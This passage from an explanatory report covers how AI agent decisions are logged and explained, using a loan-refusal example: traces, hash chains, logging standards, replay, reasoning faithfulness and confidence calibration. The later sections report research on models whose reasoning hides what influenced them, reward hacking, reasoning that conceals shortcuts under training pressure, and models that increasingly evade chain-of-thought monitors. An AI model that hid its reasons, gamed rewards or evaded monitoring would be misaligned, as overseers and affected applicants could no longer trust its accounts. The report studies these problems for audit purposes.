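│    arguments: applicant 1047, refuse
│    result: letter sent
└─ chat                            14:02:15.6 – 14:02:16.0   finished
```

An auditor can use this trace to check that the agent fetched the right person's file, that version 12 of the policy was in force that day, and that the agent opened the policy before it refused. The third model call produced the refusal, because it ended with the request to send the decision. The input to that call included the whole credit file and the whole policy, and the trace does not show which parts affected the decision.

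With content capture off, the log omits all arguments and results. It still shows that an agent called three tools in a sensible order, took about six seconds and reported no error, which is enough for an engineer who wants to know why the agent is slow. But a reader could not tell whose file the agent opened, or even whether it approved or refused the loan, because the outcome was in the arguments of the last tool call. The log therefore contains less than a level 1 record, and a lender that installed OpenTelemetry and kept the default settings may not realise this until an applicant complains.

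### Hash chains

The lender's staff could edit a trace like this one after a complaint. The hash chain, the chain of fingerprints described under FINOS's tier 3, makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, H, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The common hash function SHA-256 produces a 64-character fingerprint. Changing one letter of the text changes the fingerprint completely, and the function is designed to make it impractical to find another text with the same fingerprint.

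If e_i is the i-th log entry and ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end, the fingerprint stored with each entry is:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Each fingerprint therefore depends on its own entry and, through the previous fingerprint, on every entry before it. Here is a chain for three entries from the loan case, with a starting value of 0000 and with invented fingerprints of four characters:

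| i | Entry e_i | Fingerprint h_i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetched credit file of applicant 1047 | H(0000 ‖ e₁) = 7c1e |
| 2 | File returned: debt payments 46%, 2 missed payments | H(7c1e ‖ e₂) = b904 |
| 3 | Refused the loan | H(b904 ‖ e₃) = 25da |

Suppose an employee later changes 46% to 64% to make the refusal look more reasonable. The fingerprint of the altered entry is e83f, which does not match the b904 in the log. The employee can overwrite b904 with e83f, but then the third fingerprint must also change, say to 5a17. The chain then passes every internal check, and the alteration can be detected only if someone outside the lender holds a copy of the original 25da. If the lender deposits its latest fingerprint with an outsider once a month, its staff have up to a month to rewrite entries undetected.

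The chain does not show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the credit bureau returned another person's debts, the log contains those debts, and the chain protects them as well as it would protect the right ones. The chain also does not show that the log is complete. If the agent also looked up the applicant on social media through a tool that nobody had connected to the log, the log would have no entry for the search, and the three fingerprints would be the same. Numbering the entries would not help, since the logging software numbers only the entries it writes. An investigator is more likely to find omissions by comparing the lender's log with somebody else's, such as the credit bureau's list of requests.

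### The Agent Audit Trail draft

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a standard log format for agents with a hash chain built in. Each record has twelve mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the type of action, its outcome and the fingerprint of the previous record. There are seven types of action, among them tool calls, decisions, errors and escalations to a human. The chain works slightly differently from the formula above:

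prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

JCS puts a record's fields into a fixed order and format, so that the same record always yields the same fingerprint. "Hex" means that the fingerprint is written in hexadecimal characters. Since record N−1 already contains the fingerprint of the record before it, the effect is the same.

In this format, the loan refusal would be a decision of type "reject" with the outcome "success". The outcome field records whether the agent's action went through, and "denied" means that a policy or permission check blocked the agent. A reader who searched for "denied" to find refused applicants would get the wrong list. A decision record can also include a confidence figure, the number of alternatives the agent considered and a fingerprint of its reasoning. A reader can learn that there were two alternatives but not what they were, and can use the fingerprint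 to check a copy of the reasoning but not to recover it.

The draft's second version, from August 2026, requires a record of the authorisation before an agent in a high-risk system changes something outside itself, for example by sending a letter or moving money, and a record of the result afterwards. A log written only afterwards could include a check that never happened because nobody had built it. The time on each record comes from the logging software and doesn't prove when the record was written, so the draft also recommends timestamps from an outside authority where trust requirements are high.

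An agent that records its own actions could leave some out, so above the two lowest trust levels Sharif recommends that a separate component write the log, such as a gateway that all the agent's requests pass through. According to the draft, such a component has no incentive to omit or alter records. That may be true of the agent's incentives, but the lender usually runs the gateway too and may have its own reasons to omit or alter records. An appendix also suggests giving a compliance team or an outside auditor control of a second, append-only copy of the log, and the outside auditor would be a much stronger choice.

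The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper in the format of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit one. Sharif, who works for the company CyberSecAI, intends the draft for the standards track, but it is not an IETF standard. It expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it, and the IETF's rules allow people to cite it only as work in progress. Its list of other standards that it helps to satisfy also needs checking, for example where it describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems.

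### The ISO/IEC logging standard

ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging for AI systems of every kind, not just agents. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission are preparing it together. In the 2025 draft, a log entry can consist of a timestamp, the source of the entry, a code for the type of event, the data and a severity level. Events that can trigger an entry include software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, a user's request and the outcome of that request.

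ISO/IEC makes risk the main criterion for what to log. An organisation must consider risk when deciding which events to detect, which of them are relevant and which of those to record. Its technical documentation must explain and justify these choices, and must also cover timestamp precision, privacy limits and what the system does when the log runs out of space. Links between related entries are required only where they are technically feasible and needed to manage the risk.

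This flexibility makes sense for a standard that has to fit both a loan agent and a factory camera, but two lenders could follow it and keep quite different logs. One might record every tool result, and the other might argue that the risk justifies recording only errors and final decisions. An auditor would then have to judge the justification as well as the log.

National standards bodies voted on the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 between November 2025 and February 2026, and by June 2026 it had reached the final-draft stage, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). A European companion, prEN 18229-1, was one stage behind and open for public comment. It refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and adds its own requirements, such as choosing which events to log through risk management and covering logs in the instructions for use, according to *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*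 by VDE, the German electrotechnical association. The European standard is meant to support the logging duties in EU law.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Engineers read traces mainly to find out why a run failed. This can be slow, because a long run may contain dozens of steps and the harmful one may look ordinary.

In the airline study by Chaduvula and colleagues, GPT-5 checked the traces for six kinds of fault, such as choosing the wrong tool or abandoning the plan, without access to the outcome of the run. The paper's main finding is that losing track of the booking's state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones and reduced the probability of success by 49% in relative terms, or 36 percentage points.

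These rates correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the same paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. With so few runs and six kinds of fault to compare, the gap could be partly luck. The result also did not hold on the study's other test, AssistantBench, where a different model had to find information on the web. In that test, the same fault appeared in 45% of failures and in one of the two successes. Choosing the wrong tool appeared in 48% of failures and in neither success, but two successes are too few to conclude much from.

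Some faults may not affect the outcome. In the airline runs, GPT-5 marked incorrect tool calls more often in successes (45%) than in failures (32%). Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these errors were small and that the agent recovered from them, perhaps while attempting more complicated calls. They also fitted a simple statistical model that predicted success from the six marks. The most influential factor was whether the agent's actions matched the user's goal, followed by state tracking.

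None of these figures measures how often a model finds the right step, but TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues, comes closer. People marked and classified the errors in 148 agent traces, and models then tried to find them. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method identified the agent responsible in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Models have improved a great deal since then and would probably do better now, but a lender that uses a model to read its traces should still test it on failures whose causes its engineers already know.

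### Why replay may not reproduce a run

To confirm that a step caused a failure, an engineer can change the step and rerun the agent from there. Chaduvula and colleagues list consistency under replay among the checks that should accompany an explanation of an agent's behaviour. But a replay may go differently even if the engineer changes nothing, in which case a different result after a change proves little.

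The model is one reason a repeated run can differ from the original. Language models usually pick each word partly at random. An operator can supply a seed, a number that fixes the starting point of the random choices, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result". Even with the random choice switched off, processing a request alongside other people's can cause small rounding differences that change a word, and one different word early in a run can lead to a different tool call later. The model may also have changed since the original run, because operators often request a model by a general name and the provider decides which dated version responds. OpenTelemetry's conventions therefore have separate attributes for the model requested and the model that responded. If the provider has withdrawn the version that responded, nobody outside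 the company can run it again.

The tools are another cause, because their responses can change. A month after the refusal, the applicant's credit file has new entries and the lender may be on version 13 of its policy. The engineer therefore needs the tools' original responses, which exist only if the lender saved them. The engineer also has to disconnect the real tools, or the replay will send the applicant a second letter. If the agent takes a new path and makes a request it did not make the first time, there will be no stored response to return.

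Repeating the runs partly solves this problem. Suppose the agent refuses the stored case in 19 of 20 runs, but in only 4 of 20 runs when the lender removes the missed payments. The missed payments clearly affect this agent's decision in this case. The lender still cannot be certain that they caused the original refusal, because the agent might have refused in that run anyway. But it has much better evidence than it could get from reading the trace.

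### Storage, retention and privacy

A log without content needs little storage and processing time. Sharif estimates 500 to 800 bytes for a record with only the mandatory fields and up to 2,000 bytes with optional ones. A busy agent that produces 10,000 records a day would fill 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes in a year, which compression would reduce to perhaps a fifth or a tenth. Fingerprints and signatures add about 2 milliseconds per record. Timestamps from an outside authority take 50 to 200 milliseconds each, so Sharif recommends requesting them in batches.

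Content takes up far more space, partly because an agent normally sends the model the whole conversation so far at every step. In one of Greptime's examples, the input grows from 1,523 tokens at the first model call to 2,841 at the second. If each step adds k tokens and the operator stores the full input every time, a run of n steps takes up

k + 2k + … + nk = k·n(n + 1)/2

tokens. For 20 steps of 1,000 tokens each, that is 210,000 tokens, or somewhat under a megabyte of English text, although only 20,000 of them are new. An operator can avoid most of the repetition by storing each message once and linking to it, at the cost of some extra work to rebuild what the model received at a given step.

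Operators also have to decide how long to keep these records. Sharif recommends at least 12 months for high-risk systems and 6 months for others, and the law sets minimums for some systems. A complaint may arrive long after the decision, which is a reason to keep records longer. But the longer the lender keeps full traces, the more people's finances a leak would expose.

The Agent Audit Trail draft is meant to avoid this conflict by keeping personal data out of the log. It prohibits raw inputs and outputs and replaces them with fingerprints. If the lender later produces a credit file and says that the agent used it, an auditor can compute the file's fingerprint and compare it with the one in the log. But the log alone does not let an auditor see what the file contained or an engineer replay the run. A lender that needs the raw data for debugging must keep them in a separate system with its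 own access controls, which brings back most of the privacy risk and the storage cost.

Deletion is awkward in a hash chain because removing an entry looks like tampering. When a person exercises a legal right to erasure, the draft has the operator replace the entry with a "tombstone", a stub that keeps the original's identifier and fingerprint and gives the reason for deletion. Checking software can then accept the gap. Readers can see that an entry is missing, but they have to trust the operator's stated reason.

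Fingerprints can also reveal short, predictable content. The draft states that nobody can reverse the fingerprint of an action's content, which holds for long and unpredictable texts but not for ones that are easy to guess. If a tool's only argument is an applicant number and the lender has 50,000 applicants, an employee can compute all 50,000 fingerprints in well under a second and see which one matches. The draft treats fingerprints as potentially personal data and tells operators to deal with erasure requests for them within 30 days. Yet it also recommends keeping the fingerprint of an entry's full content in the tombstone, so that the operator can later prove the content existed. If that content was short and predictable, somebody could still work it out after the deletion.

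## Reasons stated in words

The action record of the loan refusal contains the credit file, the policy and the decision, but no reason. Level 2 adds a reason in words. A language model can easily write a convincing one, but it is much harder to establish whether it gives the real cause of the refusal. How far a reader can rely on it depends partly on when the model wrote it.

### Reasoning, summaries and later accounts

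Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. The loan agent might write the following just before it sends the refusal:

> Debt payments are 46% of income and the policy limit is 40%, so this application fails. The applicant has also missed two payments. A smaller loan wouldn't help, because the existing debts alone are over the limit. I will refuse the loan.

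Some providers hide this text from users or show only a summary, which a second model may write:

> Compared the applicant's finances with the lending policy and concluded that the application does not qualify.

A third kind of text comes after the decision. Suppose the applicant asks for a reason a week later, and the lender gives the question to the same model together with the credit file:

> We declined your application because you missed two payments, which suggested that you might not repay the loan.

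An applicant would probably accept any of the three, but the last one gives a different main reason from the first. When the model answered the applicant's question, it had the credit file but not its earlier reasoning. It could only pick a likely reason for refusal from the file, as an outsider would.

Of the three texts, only the chain of thought could have contributed to the refusal. A language model processes everything written so far before it adds the next word, so the words "so this fails" become part of the input to the decision. But the model might have refused no matter what it wrote after reading the file. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites an experiment that probed models' internal activity and found that some settled on an answer early but kept writing reasoning.

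A summary inherits any faults in the chain of thought it describes and can add its own. The invented summary, for example, leaves out both percentages and the idea of a smaller loan. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini Flash 2.5 Thought Summaries are often rude*, users discussed summaries with remarks such as "I feel a bit overqualified", and one user reported that such remarks appeared only in the summaries, never in the raw reasoning. A few forum posts about one model are weak evidence, but a lender that keeps only summaries could not check for this problem.

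*AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, argues that a model's answer when asked afterwards why it made a decision is almost certainly inaccurate, because the model has no information about how it makes decisions and nobody could have put that information in its training data. This goes too far for simple cases. If the policy limit is 40% and the applicant is at 46%, the model will probably give the right reason, though only by inferring it from the policy and the application, as any reader could.

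Debevoise also points out that people are not much better at this. A loan officer cannot list everything that influenced her decision or say how much each factor counted, and applicants have always had to make do with the main factors. The comparison is fair, but a lender can give a model the same file a thousand times with one fact changed, which it cannot do with a loan officer.

### Testing with planted facts

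Researchers use this advantage to test faithfulness. They add a fact to the input and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the added fact was one of the causes, and a faithful text should mention it. The usual measure is:

faithfulness rate = cases where the text acknowledges the added fact ÷ cases where the added fact changed the answer

The measure leaves out cases where the answer stayed the same, since the fact had no visible effect there.

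Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, applied a version of this test to loan decisions, as well as to hiring and university admissions. Their method is automatic:

1. A language model reads 30 of the applications and suggests facts that might influence a decision, such as the applicant's religion.
2. For each suggested fact, a model writes two versions of an application, one that makes the fact more prominent and one that removes it or plays it down.
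3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. A statistical test looks only at the pairs where the two decisions differ. If the fact had no effect, the decisions should flip about equally often in each direction.
5. Another model checks whether the reasoning in those pairs cites the fact. The method reports only facts that the reasoning cites in at most 30% of cases.

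Reasoning counts as citing a fact only if it addresses whether the fact matters to the decision. Dismissing religion as "not a factor" counts, but just copying it from the application does not.

Claude Sonnet 4, released by Anthropic in 2025, was one of the models tested. On 2,500 synthetic loan applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. When the decision differed between otherwise identical applications, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair with the same finances, the stated reason for the refusal was an insurmountable debt-to-income ratio, while the stated reason for the approval was that good creditworthiness outweighed that ratio. The refused applicant would have received a reason that was accurate about their debts and would have had no cause to suspect another.

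The hiring test found similar effects of gender and race in all seven models, favouring women and Black applicants by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points. These effects are small, and about a third of the effects across the three tasks have confidence intervals that include zero, so some may be due to chance. Many of the facts that influenced the models also appeared in their reasoning. When the method found no unstated effect of a fact on a model, 83% of the time this was because the fact appeared in the model's reasoning.

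Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured how often models mention a planted hint. He gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models answered each question without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, including an answer suggested by the user, one hidden in the question's metadata and one the model had supposedly given before, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, or 29% of those with a hint.

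The rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's maker and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Models least often acknowledged staying consistent with an earlier answer (35.5%) and agreeing with the user (53.9%). Young had expected the lowest rates for metadata and for hints that exploited the grading. A loan agent could also stay consistent with an earlier answer or agree with its user, for example if the lender's staff add a note that they expect a refusal.

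Young also searched for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. He takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence but suppress it in what they show the user. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Keyword searches also count texts that mention the hint and then reject it. Whatever the cause, applicants usually see only the answer, which makes them much less likely to learn about the hint than someone who reads the reasoning.

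The exact rates depend heavily on how researchers count. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points. For hints from the user, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.06, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare. The 12.4% for religion is even less comparable, because Arcuschin and colleagues report only facts that the reasoning rarely cites.

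Young's hints come from a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so a long explanation is not a sign of a faithful one. How often a model acknowledges hints can also vary greatly with the type of hint. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

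The method dates from 2023, when Turpin and colleagues showed that features of a question, such as an answer attributed to an expert, could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning instead of the question. They cut it short, reworded it or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. To test the loan agent this way, an engineer could change 46% to 36% in its reasoning and leave the credit file unchanged. If the agent still refused the loan, its written comparison with the policy limit probably had little effect on the decision.

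### What unfaithful reasoning can reveal

An applicant needs a faithful reason for one decision, but an auditor looking for problems across thousands of decisions can work with less faithful reasons. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term monitorability for how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Written reasoning can help with this even if it doesn't exactly reflect the model's computation. Baker and colleagues argue, according to Young, that it is enough for the reasoning to correlate with the behaviour that matters.

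The religion example shows why. If the reasoning cites religion in 12.4% of the decisions that religion changed, a single affected applicant will probably never find out. But if an auditor reads the reasoning for 20 such decisions, and each has the same independent chance of mentioning religion, the probability of finding at least one mention is:

1 − (1 − 0.124)²⁰ ≈ 0.93

The auditor would then know what to test for. If the reasoning didn't mention a factor, that would be weaker evidence, because some factors may never appear in the reasoning.

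Developers already use models' reasoning to monitor them. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, reproduces the reasoning of an advanced model that was supposed to repair code and was found to be reward hacking, meaning it earned a high score in a way its developers did not intend. As agents take on more complicated work, people cannot check all of it by hand. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning.

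The case for relying on a model's written reasoning is strongest when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing anything down, because the text then has to contain at least some of the work. Arcuschin and colleagues accept this argument but note that even necessary reasoning can leave out some of the information the model used. The loan application involves comparing 46% with a limit of 40%, which a modern model could do without writing anything, so the text doesn't have to contain the real reason for the decision.

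The range of tasks that models can do without written reasoning is also growing. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, describes AISI tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it could only solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without instructions.

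OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied the same two abilities and found that different parts of development affect them. Models can do more without written reasoning if they are better at predicting text after their initial training, or if their architecture is changed in certain ways. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, can give a model more control over what it writes in its reasoning, as can training on text that other models generated. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable.

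The trend is uneven. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) notes that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not exist yet. Still, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes from AISI's tests that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

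Monitoring the agent's actions helps if it does something visibly wrong, such as deleting a file. It helps much less with the loan, because a refusal for a bad reason looks exactly like a refusal for a good one. In a single case, the reasoning may be the only clue. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026), a news article about research on the problem, describes this as a weak spot for monitoring.

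### When training shapes the words

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers monitor written reasoning, but warned that its usefulness was fragile and that development decisions could damage it. Google has since measured such damage in a training run where the training process had access to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run in a passage that Cheng quotes. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of words related to reward hacking, fell by 61%. Over the same period, the features of the model's solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.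 Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the model was improving.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning. In that run, the reasoning mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that direct pressure on the text caused the drop. This is only one comparison, and the reasoning in the first run still mentioned 63.6% of the model's shortcuts at the end, so it had become less reliable but not useless.

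Other kinds of training pressure can also make reasoning less honest. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training runs with a common penalty that keeps a model's output close to what it would have written before training. With this penalty, the model learned to cheat on its tasks while its reasoning described an honest attempt, possibly because honest-sounding reasoning was closer to the original model's text. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for a higher score, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

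A lender could easily cause the same problem if its staff found the word "religion" in an agent's reasoning and retrained the model until the word disappeared. The applicants' religion might still affect just as many decisions, but an auditor could no longer find it in the text. It would be safer to keep the reasoning as it is and use paired applications to check whether the decisions have changed.

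### Explanations tied to the trace

An agent's account of finished work can be wrong about what happened as well as why. For example, an agent may report that it checked an applicant's payslip when it never opened one. A reader with the trace could catch that error, but may have nothing to check a false account of a model's reasons against.

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, try to prevent such errors by tying every statement in an explanation to an entry in the agent's trace. Their method works after the run has finished and needs no access to the model:

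1. Software converts the trace into a standard sequence of actions and observations. It keeps what the agent wrote separate from what the tools returned.
2. A language model splits the agent's goal into requirements that can each be checked separately.
3. At each step, the model proposes which requirements the agent treated as settled, judging by the agent's next action. It also proposes what evidence the agent had. Each proposal includes a pointer to the relevant entry in the trace.
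4. Ordinary software checks the pointers and discards any that lead to a missing entry or one of the wrong kind. In an optional further check, the cited text must also imply that the agent had met the requirement. A requirement without a valid pointer stays open.
5. The software compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence and gives each requirement a label.
6. A language model turns the resulting report into prose and may use only what the report contains.

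The labels come from three yes-or-no questions. Did the agent act as if the requirement was settled? Is there evidence for it in the agent's own text, such as its reasoning or the inputs it gave to tools? Is there evidence for it in what the tools returned? Vineis and colleagues treat four of the eight possible combinations of answers as consistent and the other four as mismatches.

For the loan refusal, suppose that the policy also requires a payslip to confirm the applicant's income, and that the credit file contains a note that the applicant disputes one of the missed payments. The report might then include these rows:

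| Requirement | Treated as settled? | Evidence in agent's text? | Evidence from tools? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find debt payments as a share of income | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Find the policy limit on debt | Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| Confirm income from a payslip | Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| Find out whether the applicant disputes an entry | No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |

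The third and fourth rows are mismatches. The agent refused the loan without seeing a payslip, and it ignored the note about the dispute. The chain of thought at the start of the section mentions neither problem, but an explanation based on this report would include both, and the applicant could use either one to challenge the refusal.

The label "self grounded" counts as consistent but is more doubtful than the others. A requirement can receive it when the agent writes "income confirmed" in its reasoning but no tool ever returned a payslip, because the agent's own text is treated as evidence. The label does show where the evidence came from, and an auditor should probably treat it as a warning. The first of the three questions also requires some interpretation, since a language model has to infer from the agent's next action what the agent treated as settled.

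Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces of agents that answered questions with the help of tools such as web search and a calculator. They compared it with two simpler approaches that used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In one, a single prompt asked the model to fill in the whole report. In the other, a single prompt asked it to explain the trace directly in prose. Human annotators built their own reports for 32 of the traces and rated the explanations:

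| Measure | Full method | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the human-made report, from 0 to 1 | 0.816 | 0.061 |
| Explanations rated unfaithful to the trace | 0% | 46% |
| Explanations with a positive overall rating | 97% | 31% |
| Traces with no explanation after 20 attempts | 0 of 548 | 99 of 548 |

The agreement score is the share of requirements, counted over all steps, that a report gets completely right. A single wrong pointer or label makes an entry count as wrong, which partly explains the single prompt's very low score. Some attempts failed because long traces exceeded the limit of the researchers' free plan. A stronger model might also do much better with a single prompt. But the annotators' ratings of the prose do not depend on this strict scoring, and the full method lost only one of 104 paired comparisons with direct explanations.

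Direct explanations often seemed better than they were. Annotators agreed that 73% of them contained the essential information, yet judged 46% unfaithful to the trace. In the sample that both a language model and the annotators rated, the model gave 83% of the direct explanations a positive overall rating, while the annotators gave one to 22%. The model was more useful when it could compare an explanation with the structured report, identifying 14 of the 16 explanations that annotators had found unfaithful. A lender that wants a model to check its explanations should therefore give it something reliable to compare them with.

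The human evaluation used only 12 different questions, and every task was question answering. The method also depends on the quality of the trace. Its agreement scores were 0.904 and 0.842 for two agents whose traces recorded their tool calls, but only 0.644 for an agent whose traces were mostly its own reasoning. If the lender's log omits what the tools returned, the method has no external evidence to cite.

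Vineis and colleagues call their explanations faithful because they match the trace, which is a narrower claim than faithfulness to the cause of the decision. Their method does not check whether the agent's final answer was correct. It also cannot detect false information returned by a tool, or an influence that does not show in the agent's behaviour or reasoning. Suppose the agent would have approved the loan if the credit file had not contained a sentence about the applicant's religion. The report could still show debt payments of 46%, a limit of 40% and a refusal, each with a valid pointer and a consistent label.

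## Confidence estimates in decision records

A sentence of reasons leaves the reader to work out which facts, which rule and how much doubt lay behind a decision. A structured decision record, the level 3 record, gives each of these its own field. The loan refusal might look like this:

```
decision       refuse, applicant 1047
evidence       debt payments 46% of income   (credit file)
               2 missed payments             (credit file)
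rule           personal loans policy, version 12:
               debt payments at most 40% of income
confidence     0.90
alternatives   smaller loan: rejected, existing debts
               alone are over the limit
```

Ordinary software can copy the figures and the policy version from the trace, where an auditor can check them. The record needs the version to show which limit applied at the time, since the lender may later raise the limit to 50%. The model supplies the rest, including the confidence and the rejected alternatives. Separate fields also make records searchable. A lender could list every refusal under version 12 with a confidence below 0.7, which would be hard to do with 10,000 letters.

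Proposals differ on which fields a decision record should contain. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) proposes that every system action come with its claims, evidence, uncertainty and policy context. Decision software from the company DecisionRules can attach four fields to an AI agent's output: a probability between 0 and 1, a reason in plain language, phrases copied from the input, and warnings about values the model had to infer. It has no field for a rule or for alternatives. The warnings are still useful because a single probability for the whole output cannot show which value is doubtful.

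### The Minimal Explanation Packet

Raza and colleagues propose a larger record, the Minimal Explanation Packet, which software would assemble for each decision. It typically contains:

- a short summary of the agent's plan, with the main decision points and the rejected alternatives
- references to the evidence, with fingerprints of the sources
- the inputs, outputs and errors of the tool calls
- the guardrails that the run triggered and any disparities between groups of people
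- signatures and timestamps
- estimates of energy use, carbon emissions and computing steps

Before the system releases a decision, a gate checks that the packet is signed, that its fingerprints match the trace, that the plan agrees closely enough with what the agent did, and that any disparity between groups is below a set limit. If a check fails, the gate flags the decision, notifies a person and rolls it back. The lender would have to run the gate before the agent sends the letter, because a sent letter can't be rolled back. The disparity check also needs data beyond this one decision, because a single refusal can't show a gap between groups.

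The example packet in the survey has no confidence field. Chaduvula and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the survey, describe the packet more loosely as an explanation, the evidence and context behind it, and signs of its reliability. They include the model's confidence in their example for a simple text classifier but not in the one for an airline agent. Raza and colleagues leave trials of the packet to future work. A lender that adopted the packet would have to add a confidence field and decide what the number should mean.

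### What the number is a probability of

Someone who reads "confidence 0.90" in the loan record might think that the applicant had a 90% chance of defaulting, that an experienced loan officer would very probably refuse too, or that the agent would refuse again in nine runs out of ten. These are different events, and the usual ways of getting a number from a language model do not all measure the same one:

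| Method | How it works | What the number is a probability of |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | The model writes a number along with its answer or afterwards | Whatever the question specifies, if the model's number behaves like a probability at all |
| Token probabilities | Software reads how likely the model considered each word of its answer | That the model would write these words after the text so far |
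| Repeated sampling | The model answers the same case many times and software measures agreement | That another run would give the same answer |
| Trained estimator | A second, usually much smaller model learns from answers that somebody has marked right or wrong | That the markers would accept an answer like this one |

Token probabilities depend on wording. If the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.70 and "decline" 0.25, the first figure understates the probability that it will turn the applicant down. Written reasoning inflates the probability of the decision it states. Once the agent has written "I will refuse the loan", the word "refuse" in its next tool call is almost certain, however poor the reasoning was. Some providers do not return token probabilities.

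Sampling avoids the wording problem if software groups answers by meaning, but every extra run costs money. An agent that refuses the same case in 19 of 20 runs has an agreement of 0.95, but those refusals will be wrong if the agent misreads the policy the same way each time.

A trained estimator can use information that the model does not put into words. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, attached one to a small open model. It reads the model's internal state after the last word of the answer, a list of 2,304 numbers, and computes

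p̂ = σ(w·z + b)

where z is the standardised list, w and b are weights learned from marked answers, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For models whose internal states are hidden, they trained other estimators on the text of the question, context and answer.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts decisions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

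ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of decisions in bin b, N is the total, and the other two terms are the share of right decisions and the average stated confidence in the bin. Suppose a lender checks 200 decisions by its agent:

| Stated confidence | Decisions | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 74 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 58 | 0.02 |

The ECE is ½ × 0.16 + ½ × 0.02 = 0.09. Nearly all of it comes from the decisions the agent was most confident about. With less tidy data, the result also depends on how the analyst chooses the bins. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, warn that this choice can change which method ranks best, and that small samples inflate the error.

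Somebody also has to establish which decisions were right. Software tests can do this for a coding agent, but a lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender could ask experienced loan officers to decide a random sample of the same cases, and the confidence estimate would then be the probability that the system's decision matches theirs.

### Calibrated scores that cannot find the errors

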